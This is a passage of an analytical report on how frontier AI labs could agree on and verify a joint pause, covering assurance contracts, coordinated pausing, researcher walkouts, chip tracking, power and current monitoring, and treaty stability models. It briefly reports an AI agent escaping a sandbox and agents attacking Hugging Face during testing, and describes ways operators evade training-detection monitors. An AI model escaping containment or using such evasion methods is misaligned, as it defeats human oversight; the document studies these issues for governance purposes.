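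The same thing can happen with five labs. Suppose they need 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others to have paused before they will pause themselves. The lab that needs nobody pauses first, which is enough for the lab that needs one, and so on until all five have paused. If the first lab instead needs one other to have paused, nobody starts and all five keep racing, even though four of the labs are as willing to pause as before and the fifth is only slightly more cautious.

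Granovetter concluded that inferring people's preferences from how a group ends up behaving is risky. Five racing labs might be one small change away from a joint pause, or they might be nowhere near one, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock has no threshold that the others could meet. An outsider who sees only the racing can't tell which.

The model also treats all rivals as interchangeable. A real lab probably cares more about whether its closest competitor has stopped than about how many labs have.

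Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the result less sensitive to small differences between groups. Among labs, an accident might provide that randomness if it led one company to stop for its own reasons and others followed. OpenAI stopped part of its work in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox. But rivals probably don't see a company repairing its own systems as the start of a joint pause, and labs can't rely on an accident happening at a useful time.

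### Counting signatures instead of pauses

The five labs that got stuck, with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, could all pause if they counted signed pledges instead of pauses, although none was willing to go first. Each lab would sign a promise to pause on a fixed date if enough others to meet its threshold had to pause on that date too. Once all five had signed, each would have four other signatories, which meets every threshold, so all five would have to pause.

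This is an assurance contract, an agreement in which pledges bind only once enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding websites do the same when they refund everyone if a project misses its target. Signing is much safer for a lab than pausing, because if too few rivals sign, it can keep racing with the rest. The loss from stopping alone, discussed in the previous section, falls to almost nothing, so a lab that wants a joint pause should sign even if it thinks the others probably won't.

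The damage from a refusal depends on which lab refuses. Suppose five labs promise to pause if at least 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the others do, respectively. If the lab that needs four others refuses, the remaining four still pause. If the lab that needs three refuses, the lab that needs four drops out too, and three labs pause. If the lab that needs two refuses, only the two most willing labs pause. If either of those two refuses, the lab that needs four drops out, which leaves too few for the lab that needs three, and so on until nobody has to pause. An organiser should therefore secure the most willing labs first, even though the most reluctant ones will seem to be the obstacle.

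The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, describes a town that needs a dike six feet high, where anything lower is useless. People may refuse to help because they expect others to refuse, which would waste their work, or because they expect others to finish the dike without them. Each person gains 900 if everyone helps and 950 if the others build the dike without them, but loses 100 by working when nobody else does. If the mayor starts work only once enough people have agreed to help, nobody risks losing 100, but a person still gains 50 more by staying at home while the others build. If the mayor starts only once everyone has agreed, that incentive to stay at home also disappears, because a single refusal means no dike.

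If a pledge took effect only once every lab had signed, no lab could refuse and then race while the others paused. Each lab would be choosing between a joint pause and a joint race. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma, which prefers the joint pause, would sign as long as it trusted the others to keep their word, while a lab in a deadlock, which prefers the joint race, would refuse. A lab might also refuse because it thought the terms were unenforceable, so a refusal would not prove that it was in a deadlock.

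If the pledge can take effect with only some of the labs, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma is again tempted to stay out and race while the others pause. Requiring every lab to join removes this free-rider problem but lets any one lab block the pause.

### Paying labs to sign

An assurance contract can also fail because nobody signs. If each lab expects another to refuse, it has no reason to think signing will achieve anything, so even a small burden can deter it. In Tabarrok's town the burden is a walk to the town hall. For a lab it might be legal advice, nervous investors or questions from competition authorities. Tabarrok and his co-authors argue, in the abstract of a later paper listed in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, that most crowdfunding campaigns fail because the standard contract leaves people waiting for one another.

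Five labs should find it easier than a crowd to assure one another, since they can sign in public one at a time. Once four have signed, the fifth knows that its signature decides whether the joint pause happens, so it will sign if it wants one. The fourth lab can predict this, so it has a reason to sign too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier lab. But the reasoning fails if one lab suspects that another secretly prefers to race.

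Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails. His example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) is a project that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. The organiser will build it if all ten pay $80, and if any of them refuses, will refund the others and pay them $5 each. Signing is the better choice whatever the others do. If anyone else refuses, a signer gains $5, and if all the others sign, a signer gains $20 by paying $80 for something worth $100. Tabarrok cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

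The bonus for labs could be fairly small. No lab pauses if the contract fails, so the bonus only has to outweigh the drawbacks of signing. Cash would mean little to companies of this size, but a government might offer something they want more, such as an advantage in bidding for public contracts.

Paying signers a bonus if the contract fails would also attract insincere signatures. In Tabarrok's model, if the project is worth less to people than its price, the contract ends up one signature short and everyone who signed collects the bonus. Similarly, four labs could sign because each was sure that the fifth would refuse. The four would appear willing to pause, and the public might well blame the fifth, which had been honest about its unwillingness.

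No one knows how much each lab values a joint pause. Tabarrok assumed that people's valuations were private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Under that assumption, the contract that earned the organiser most succeeded only about half the time in large groups, even with the project's cost set to zero. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also gives reason to doubt that such contracts can raise a lot of money under realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. An organiser dealing with five labs could at least ask each one how much it values a pause, though the answers might not be truthful.

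The larger difficulty is that a crowdfunding site can collect $80 in advance and hold it until the total reaches its target, but nobody can collect a pause in advance. A lab that has signed still has to stop work on the agreed day and stay stopped for weeks or months. The refund idea could help gather signatures, but it would not make the labs keep their pledges.

### Seven things a usable pledge needs

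To decide whether to sign, a lab has to know what it would be agreeing to and what the others would have to do. Outsiders need the same information to tell whether a lab has kept its word.

1. Named parties. A pledge should list the companies whose signatures count, or give a test for deciding which ones do. Anthropic said in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That names nobody, so a lab could always say that one more signature was missing.

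2. A trigger. The signatories need to settle how many signatures make the pledge binding and what then starts the pause, which could be a date or a test result. The capability limits that Pachocki proposed in November could become a trigger once developers had agreed on the numbers and, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports he wanted, on the improvements in monitoring needed before each limit. Altman himself called the proposed limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

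3. The activity limited. A pledge that covers only training runs would let labs go on using their finished models to do research for the next ones. One that covers all research would stop the safety work for which the pause is supposed to make time.

4. A verifier. Each signatory needs some way to find out whether the others have stopped. The tools for doing this are a subject of their own, but the pledge must at least say who will look and what access they will have.

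5. A deadline. Without a closing date for signatures, a lab can say for ever that it would sign if the others did. With one, a lab that has not signed by then has refused. The pause itself also needs an end date or a review date, since few companies would agree to stop for an unknown time.

6. A response to breach. The others might resume work immediately, or claim a sum that the signatories had set aside in advance. They should also agree on how much evidence they need, or one rumour about a rival's training run could end the pause.

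7. A rule for restarting. Someone has to decide when the pause is over and whether all the labs resume together. A lab that expected its rivals to restart a week early would have a reason to prepare its own early restart.

The closing date for signatures would be the easiest of these terms to set, and it may reveal the most about what labs want. Verification is probably the hardest.

### Coordinated pausing

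The most detailed design is the five-step scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. Other developers then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. During the pause, the failed model's developer contains and investigates it and puts better safeguards in place. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may have to be higher than the one that started the pause.

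This is a clever answer to the problem of who goes first. One lab pauses when its model fails a capability test, and the others pause because they pledged to follow. The test result triggers the first pause, which was missing in the group with thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weakness is that a lab that fails must stop its own work and tell its competitors, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Alaga and Schuett recognise that developers may train models to pass the tests without making them safer, and suggest keeping the test questions private.

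Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their coordinated pausing scheme. In the voluntary version, developers promise nothing, publish their test results and respond to public pressure. In a pausing agreement, they sign a contract, monitor each other and face penalties for breaking it. In the mutual auditor version, one outside auditor tests everyone's models, notifies the other labs of a failure and decides when work can resume. In the last version, the law requires all this and a regulator enforces it. They like the voluntary version least and think developers should eventually face legal requirements, but they think the mutual auditor version comes close to the best balance between desirability and feasibility.

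Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey is evidence that the principle is popular among experts, but only weak evidence that labs would sign. Alaga and Schuett were sceptical that developers would enter a legally binding agreement. Because a lab could break a contract, pay the penalty and carry on, they suggested large penalties tied to revenue.

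A lagging lab could abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to catch up, and a leading lab could do so to hold its competitors back. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and whistleblower protection, arguing that faking a failed test would require several teams to cooperate.

Critics of the paper have raised problems with the auditor in particular. Auditing is profitable, so a single auditor is unlikely to keep the market to itself. Labs could then shop around for a lenient one, and auditors might compete to be the least demanding. The risk of lawsuits over lost profits would also make an auditor hesitate to order a pause. Critics also object that labs sell some models privately to individual clients, and neither the public nor rival labs would know about those sales.

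One critic accepted that labs should not release a dangerous model but saw no reason to stop developing it. July's attack on Hugging Face is good evidence against this view. The agents attacked an outside company while OpenAI was testing them, so a model can do harm before any customer has used it.

Two undefined terms would stop a lab from signing the pledge now. Alaga and Schuett deliberately left open how dangerous a test result must be to start a pause and which models count as similar to the one that failed. Until someone settles both, labs can't tell what the pledge would require of them.

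### A walkout by researchers

A May 2026 proposal describes a conditional pledge by researchers instead of companies. It was inspired by synthetic biologists' decision to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Researchers at frontier labs would promise to stop work that advances AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at all the labs promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. They would first be surveyed on what terms they might accept.

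The proposal counts signatures instead of pauses, so it avoids the problem of who goes first. It also needs no chief executive's consent. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so that signatories could see how close they were to the trigger and make plans. It is one of the few proposals to name its parties: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and DeepSeek. It left most of the other terms blank, including the number of signatures and the length of the walkout.

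Signing would be safe, but walking out would be risky. Granovetter used strikes as an example because workers who strike with only a few others run a high risk. Here the trigger would guarantee that others walked out too, but researchers could still lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would have 60 days to find another employer. Chinese researchers might face worse. The website would also have to check that signatories really worked at the labs, and there seemed to be no entirely risk-free way to verify a work email address.

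The July statement gives some idea of how cautious researchers are. Nearly a quarter of its signatories on 28 July (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier*, even though the statement did not require them to do anything. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Researchers know that the companies would be unlikely to endorse a walkout.

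A walkout would also slow the labs less as AI systems took over more of the work. Tech Trenches, a blog sharply critical of Anthropic, quotes an Anthropic index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and "leads" is vague. But if the trend is close to that steep, researchers have more power to slow the frontier now than they will in a year or two.

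The trigger would also need care. If most of the signatures came from one company, a walkout would mainly help its competitors. Requiring a similar share of researchers at every lab to sign would prevent this, but then the staff of one unwilling company could block the walkout.

### Small steps for rivals to match

A lab can also act first on a small scale and invite others to do the same. Anthropic, for example, committed to embedded evaluators. Altman promised to match the commitment, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other labs. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, and said in November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable.

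Going first in this way can make sense even for a lab that expects to lose by it. If a short pause has a tenth of the assurance payoffs from the previous section, a lab that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of joining expects 0.2 from pausing and 0.25 from racing, a loss of 0.05. But a full joint pause would be worth 2 more to the lab than a full race, so the short pause would be worth the loss if it raised the chance of a full joint pause by more than 2.5 percentage points. The shorter pause limits what the lab can lose while it learns whether its rival will join, but it doesn't change how confident the lab must be beforehand, since all the payoffs shrink together.

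This depends on the labs learning something about each other from the step. Amodei described one way this could happen. When Anthropic hires someone who had other offers but came because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the other companies why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked this but suspected that candidates might praise the practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of how much it mattered. Rivals also have more reason to copy a cheap practice that attracts recruits than a delay that loses them sales.

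Anthropic has also not said what it would do if OpenAI delayed a model too, or if nobody did. The invitation would be much stronger if, for instance, Anthropic had promised to extend its delay by another two weeks for each rival that followed. Each new delay would then give the next lab a reason to follow, and observers could tell whether the labs were responding to one another or acting at about the same time by coincidence.

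In the Associated Press report that WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work the 14-day rule covers. Embedded evaluators could probably check the dates and the work covered, since Amodei wanted them to verify that labs keep their commitments, but the blog found no evidence that anyone would check the 14 days.

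The table compares the three designs, using the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing.

| What a pledge needs | Coordinated pausing | Researchers' walkout | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parties | Whoever signs, ideally every frontier lab | Staff at seven named labs | Anthropic alone |
| Trigger | A failed danger test, level not set | Enough signatures, number not set | Anthropic's own decision |
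| Activity limited | Training and release of the failed model and similar ones; publication of related research | Work on capabilities | Pretraining of one model |
| Verifier | The auditor | None for the walkout itself | None announced |
| Deadline | None | A set number of months; no closing date for signatures | January, with possible extension |
| Response to breach | Left to the auditor and its contracts | None | None |
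| Rule for restarting | Auditor's permission | Automatic when the months are up | Anthropic's own judgement |

Coordinated pausing comes closest to a complete agreement, but its central definitions are missing. The walkout has the simplest way to end a pause. Anthropic's delay lacks most of the items on the list, but it is the only one of the three that anyone has carried out.

### When the trigger needs everyone

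Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's June position on a slowdown as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will always refuse. Anthropic had set out a condition for a slowdown rather than made a pledge, but the objection applies to any promise that depends on every rival agreeing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think Anthropic's position was a genuine call to slow down. He may be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but a lab with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer without risking a slowdown if it was sure that one rival would refuse. Meta's opposition to the planned standards body suggests that Meta might refuse.

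The obvious remedy is to lower the number of rivals that must sign before the pledge takes effect. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 41%, but the chance that at least three sign is 82%. Letting one rival stay out therefore doubles the chance that the pledge takes effect and that the labs that signed have to keep it.

A lab outside the agreement can race while the others pause, and how much this matters depends on which lab it is. A company a year behind the frontier would gain ground during a pause of a few months without taking the lead, whereas a pause without one of the leaders might achieve very little. The signatories could require two or three named labs to sign, plus any one or two of the others. They could also agree that the pause ends if an outside lab comes within a certain distance of the frontier. This escape clause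 would make signing less frightening, but if it were too generous, the signatories could stop pausing as soon as any outside lab made progress.

In June Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, suggested a rule, reproduced in Willison (2026), that would bind only the leading lab. The lab with the top-ranked model would not use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he argued that a lab that does could start with itself. He claimed that, by definition, the frontier could not advance under this rule. That seems wrong, because the second-placed lab could use the best model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to that lab instead. Still, the rule doesn't require every lab to agree, and it would test whether a leading lab cares more about slowing the frontier than about staying ahead.

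The labs could also agree to a short trial pause, perhaps 30 days with no large training runs. If one of them cheated, the others would lose a month instead of a year. They would also find out whether the verifier had the access it needed, and whether they could agree on what counted as a large training run. A month is too short for much safety research, and a lab could save up ideas during the pause and use them afterwards, so the trial would be useful mainly for what the labs learned about longer pauses. They would learn very little if each could choose a month in which it had no training run planned, so an outside body should pick the date after the labs have signed.

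## What would have to be verified, and how far that is possible

A lab that signs a pledge to pause will want to know whether its rivals have stopped. How easily it can find out depends on what they promised to stop and whether the promise is definite enough to break. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House stating that they "believe" each company "should" have certain controls. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a negotiator who worked for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

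### Three limits and what each leaves to see

An agreement could limit large training runs, the use of new models to improve later ones, or the release of models to customers.

A large training run leaves physical traces. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips usually calculate in step and exchange results about once a second. A checker could look at how many chips a company has, how much power they draw, how that power rises and falls, and how much data passes between them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty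 would forbid even repeating that run.

The use of new models in research is much harder to detect. When a finished model writes code or plans an experiment for researchers, the chips run inference, just as they do when it answers a customer, so a power meter can't show who sent the request or why. A checker would need the company's records of who used which model, or people inside the company who know. Someone would also have to decide which research counts, since a single experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

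Anyone can see a public release, but it is harder to spot a private sale to a few clients or a company serving a stronger model under an older model's name. A limit on release also comes late, as July's attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Counting chips and finding them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, revised 2025) is the fullest survey of the verification tools. Like the draft treaty, it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips and a country could spread a covert training run over many small sites.

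Keeping track of chips requires counting the existing ones and recording each new one as it leaves the factory. Inspectors could start counting now, and cameras could show whether chips leave a building. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method, in which a chip responds to signals from servers around the world and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server. This method is still a proposal, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another machine respond in its place.

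Chip records show who could carry out a large run, but not how the chips are being used. They also miss chips sold or smuggled before the records began. The draft treaty therefore bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

That seems very intrusive, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares similar rules to those for addictive medicines, whose manufacturers and pharmacies already have to register and submit to inspections. The comparison works for factories and large data centres, but less well for a university department that owns 20 chips.

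### Power meters and inspectors

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could reveal a training run that the operator had declared as inference. Their detector follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs in five-minute recordings and raised false alarms on 1% of recordings without training. A meter taking two readings a second was enough.

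They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked well. By varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree, the operator escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing to train a model equally well.

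The study's main weakness is that all its power data came from a simulation. The method also works by detecting a rhythm, so it would miss training in which the chips don't work in step, and other computing jobs with a similar cycle would trigger it. It doesn't show how a lab uses its finished models.

Inspectors can look into such alarms without new technology. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace tools that don't exist yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include checks built into the chips. An inspector can count machines, compare them with the records and ask to see what is running. But an inspector sees only the sites on the list, on the days of the visit, and would need technical help or access to the company's code to tell one program from another.

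How many inspections are enough is partly a political question. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

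### Checking what the chips are doing

A checker could also ask a company to declare its work and then test the declaration, for example by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results. This needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more practical. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send out answers but too slow for training with other groups. This would probably need only small changes to existing equipment. The limit would not stop a lab from using a finished model for research, because that is also inference.

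A more ambitious idea is to put a secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the processor if anyone tampers with it. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

According to the review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), as of April nobody had systematically tested whether such checks on chips could withstand deliberate evasion. Several studies have since tried. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that two earlier teams identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises new to their methods.

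Kimpson took the opposite approach, clamping a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording the current while the chip was idle or running inference. He had software flag anything that looked different, without giving it any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also found all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds.

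The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that an operator who secretly ran training for 90 seconds while the verifier was setting the alarm threshold could stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. Testing the monitor on ordinary training didn't reveal the problem, because the monitor still detected that training. He used a single chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

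False alarms would also be numerous at a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One event is too few to estimate a rate from. A verifier could also combine the signals of many chips, but nobody has yet shown how well that works at the size of a real data centre.

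Another possibility is to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The recordings would give a verifier raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but someone would still have to work out whether that use broke the agreement.

Company logs look more promising than sensors for verifying how labs use new models in research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database recording the hours, type of work, user and model for every computing job, and publish a summary. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing before a slowdown to 20% afterwards. The same database could show whether a lab had waited before using a new model for research, as Anthropic's 14-day rule requires. A company could cheat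 by labelling research as customer service. The system is still a proposal, and Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

After a release, outside evaluators can't be sure that customers are using the model they tested unless they have a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic and several collaborators built FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking an answer of about a thousand tokens (pieces of text) takes about 17 seconds, but producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as producing the answers. If a checker picked one answer in a thousand for proof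 after the company had sent it, the proofs would add only about 7% to the company's computing.

Anthropic says that proofs of a model's identity could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). These proofs could expose a swapped model, but they can't show that a company isn't running another model elsewhere, so verifying a pause would still require counting the company's chips.

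### People on the inside

An embedded evaluator could find out things that meters don't record, such as how researchers use an unreleased model, why a job is labelled as customer service, or whether a team has started preparing the next training run. But a lab can hide a project from its evaluators, as it can from its own staff, and evaluators need the lab's permission to be there. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in.

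Interviews and whistleblowers help most where a lab is hiding something. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to work, because both methods have a long record in other fields and can be used to check almost any claim. The draft treaty relies on them to enforce its limits on research, which can be done on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to keep in touch with many of them. Neither method needs new technology, but witnesses need protection from their employers, and sometimes from their governments. If AI agents do more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who might report it.

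The table shows which tools could help to check each limit.

| Tool | Large training runs | New models used in research | Release | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Show who could carry one out | No | No | Counting possible now; remote location only proposed |
| Site power meters | Yes, if the chips work in step | No | No | Tested on simulated data |
| Inspectors | Yes | Only with access to logs or code | Only with access to logs | Possible now |
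| Current sensors on chips | Yes | No | No | Prototype on one chip |
| Limits on links between chips | Prevent most | No | No | Proposed |
| Audited computing logs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Proposed |
| Proofs of which model answered | No | No | Yes, for the answers checked | Prototype |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised by some labs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible now |

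The use of new models in research is the activity that most worries Amodei and many of the July signatories, but a checker would have to rely almost entirely on company records and on people to verify it.

### Who has to be convinced

An embedded evaluator can become fairly sure that a lab has paused by reading its logs and questioning its staff. The same evidence can do little to reassure a rival lab. The rival can't read the logs, because they would reveal the first lab's research plans, so it has to rely on what the evaluator reports.

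Whether a rival accepts an evaluator's findings depends on who the evaluator is. Anthropic has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that industry sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, which they think competitors would never accept. METR's findings might therefore fail to reassure OpenAI or Meta even if they were sound. The labs could choose an evaluator together, or each could choose one and require the evaluators to agree. Proofs like FlashProve's avoid part of the problem, because a rival could check them itself without seeing the model.

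A foreign government would probably trust neither an American lab nor an American evaluator, since Washington could put pressure on both. It would want its own inspectors and instruments, as in Kimpson's test, where the verifier owns the sensor and the operator can't touch it. But visits and sensors that reassure one side can also expose the other's secrets. According to War on the Rocks, better AI analysis makes this worse, because it helps inspectors detect cheating and also work out things they were not meant to learn.

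The public can see whether a lab has released a model but can check very little else. For the rest it depends on published reports, which are useful only if readers know what the auditor tested. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditors must test. The public might therefore learn little from a clean report about whether a lab had slowed down.

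### Companies are easier to check than countries

Scher and Thiergart designed their survey for a hard case, an agreement between the United States and China that either government might use its full resources to break. A state can build a secret site, order its power company to keep quiet, threaten witnesses and refuse to let inspectors in.

Five American companies would find it much harder to cheat. They buy most of their chips from a few suppliers who keep invoices, and their staff often move to rival labs. Congress could require them to open their records, and courts could punish them for lying. The government could also learn from suppliers and power companies how much computing they have. Verification would still be difficult, especially for internal use of new models, but a pause among the five could probably start with chip counts, logs, interviews and evaluators, without waiting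 for secure processors.

Small violations would also matter less. If a lab hid 5% of its computing power during a pause of a few months, it would gain something, but probably not enough to take the lead. A state that hid a whole data centre for years could gain much more. Scher and Thiergart say that many of their tools would also work for domestic regulation, and suggest that analysts look specifically at less capable adversaries.

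Verifying a pause among American companies could give the labs a reason to trust one another, and they would learn which verification tools work before governments had to rely on them. But it would not address Amodei's worry that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI.

### How long a pause can hold

Even good monitoring helps only if the honest side has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's working paper, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause frontier AI.

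The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If r is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower's monthly progress is r + δG. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

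T = ln(1 + δG/r) / δ months.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which soon runs out. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% from them, so none of the three figures is a measurement.

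So a leader can pause for longer than its lead suggests. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The second country's pause lowers the risk by only two points, which counts against the claim that stopping alone would not help. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, it matters much more whether the follower joins, because the risk is 99% if both race, 94% if the leader pauses alone and 79% after a joint pause of 24 months.

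Gan asks whether the countries would keep an agreement. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody checked.

If monitoring catches a cheat in time for the other country to restart its own programme, the cheat ends up in a race and receives 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 × 0.68 + 1.0 × 0.32, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating without detecting every case.

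But neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. When the honest side has 12 months to respond, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time costs each country about 0.86, so both would pay. With 6 months, they would have to look twice as often for the same chance, which would cost each about 1.72, so both would refuse. The cost equals the gain when the honest side has 6.89 months.

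The time the follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause. Neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it cheated a year into the pause, and 5.74 months after two years. The time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, after which monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, even though the leader is as far ahead as when the pause began.

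This result assumes that the two sides agree on a 36-month pause, that computing power doubles every six months, that the leader can restart at once, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Gan also assumes that a secret advance is decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so month 18.9 illustrates how the parts fit together and is not a forecast. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different dates.

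| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond shrinks as well | 12.4 |
| Both do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
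| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The model may overstate how well monitoring would work. It leaves out false alarms, which Kimpson's results suggest could be common. With a 32% chance of getting caught, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A government that wanted to catch 90% of cheats in time would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Even with monitoring, both countries might still race only because each expects the other to.

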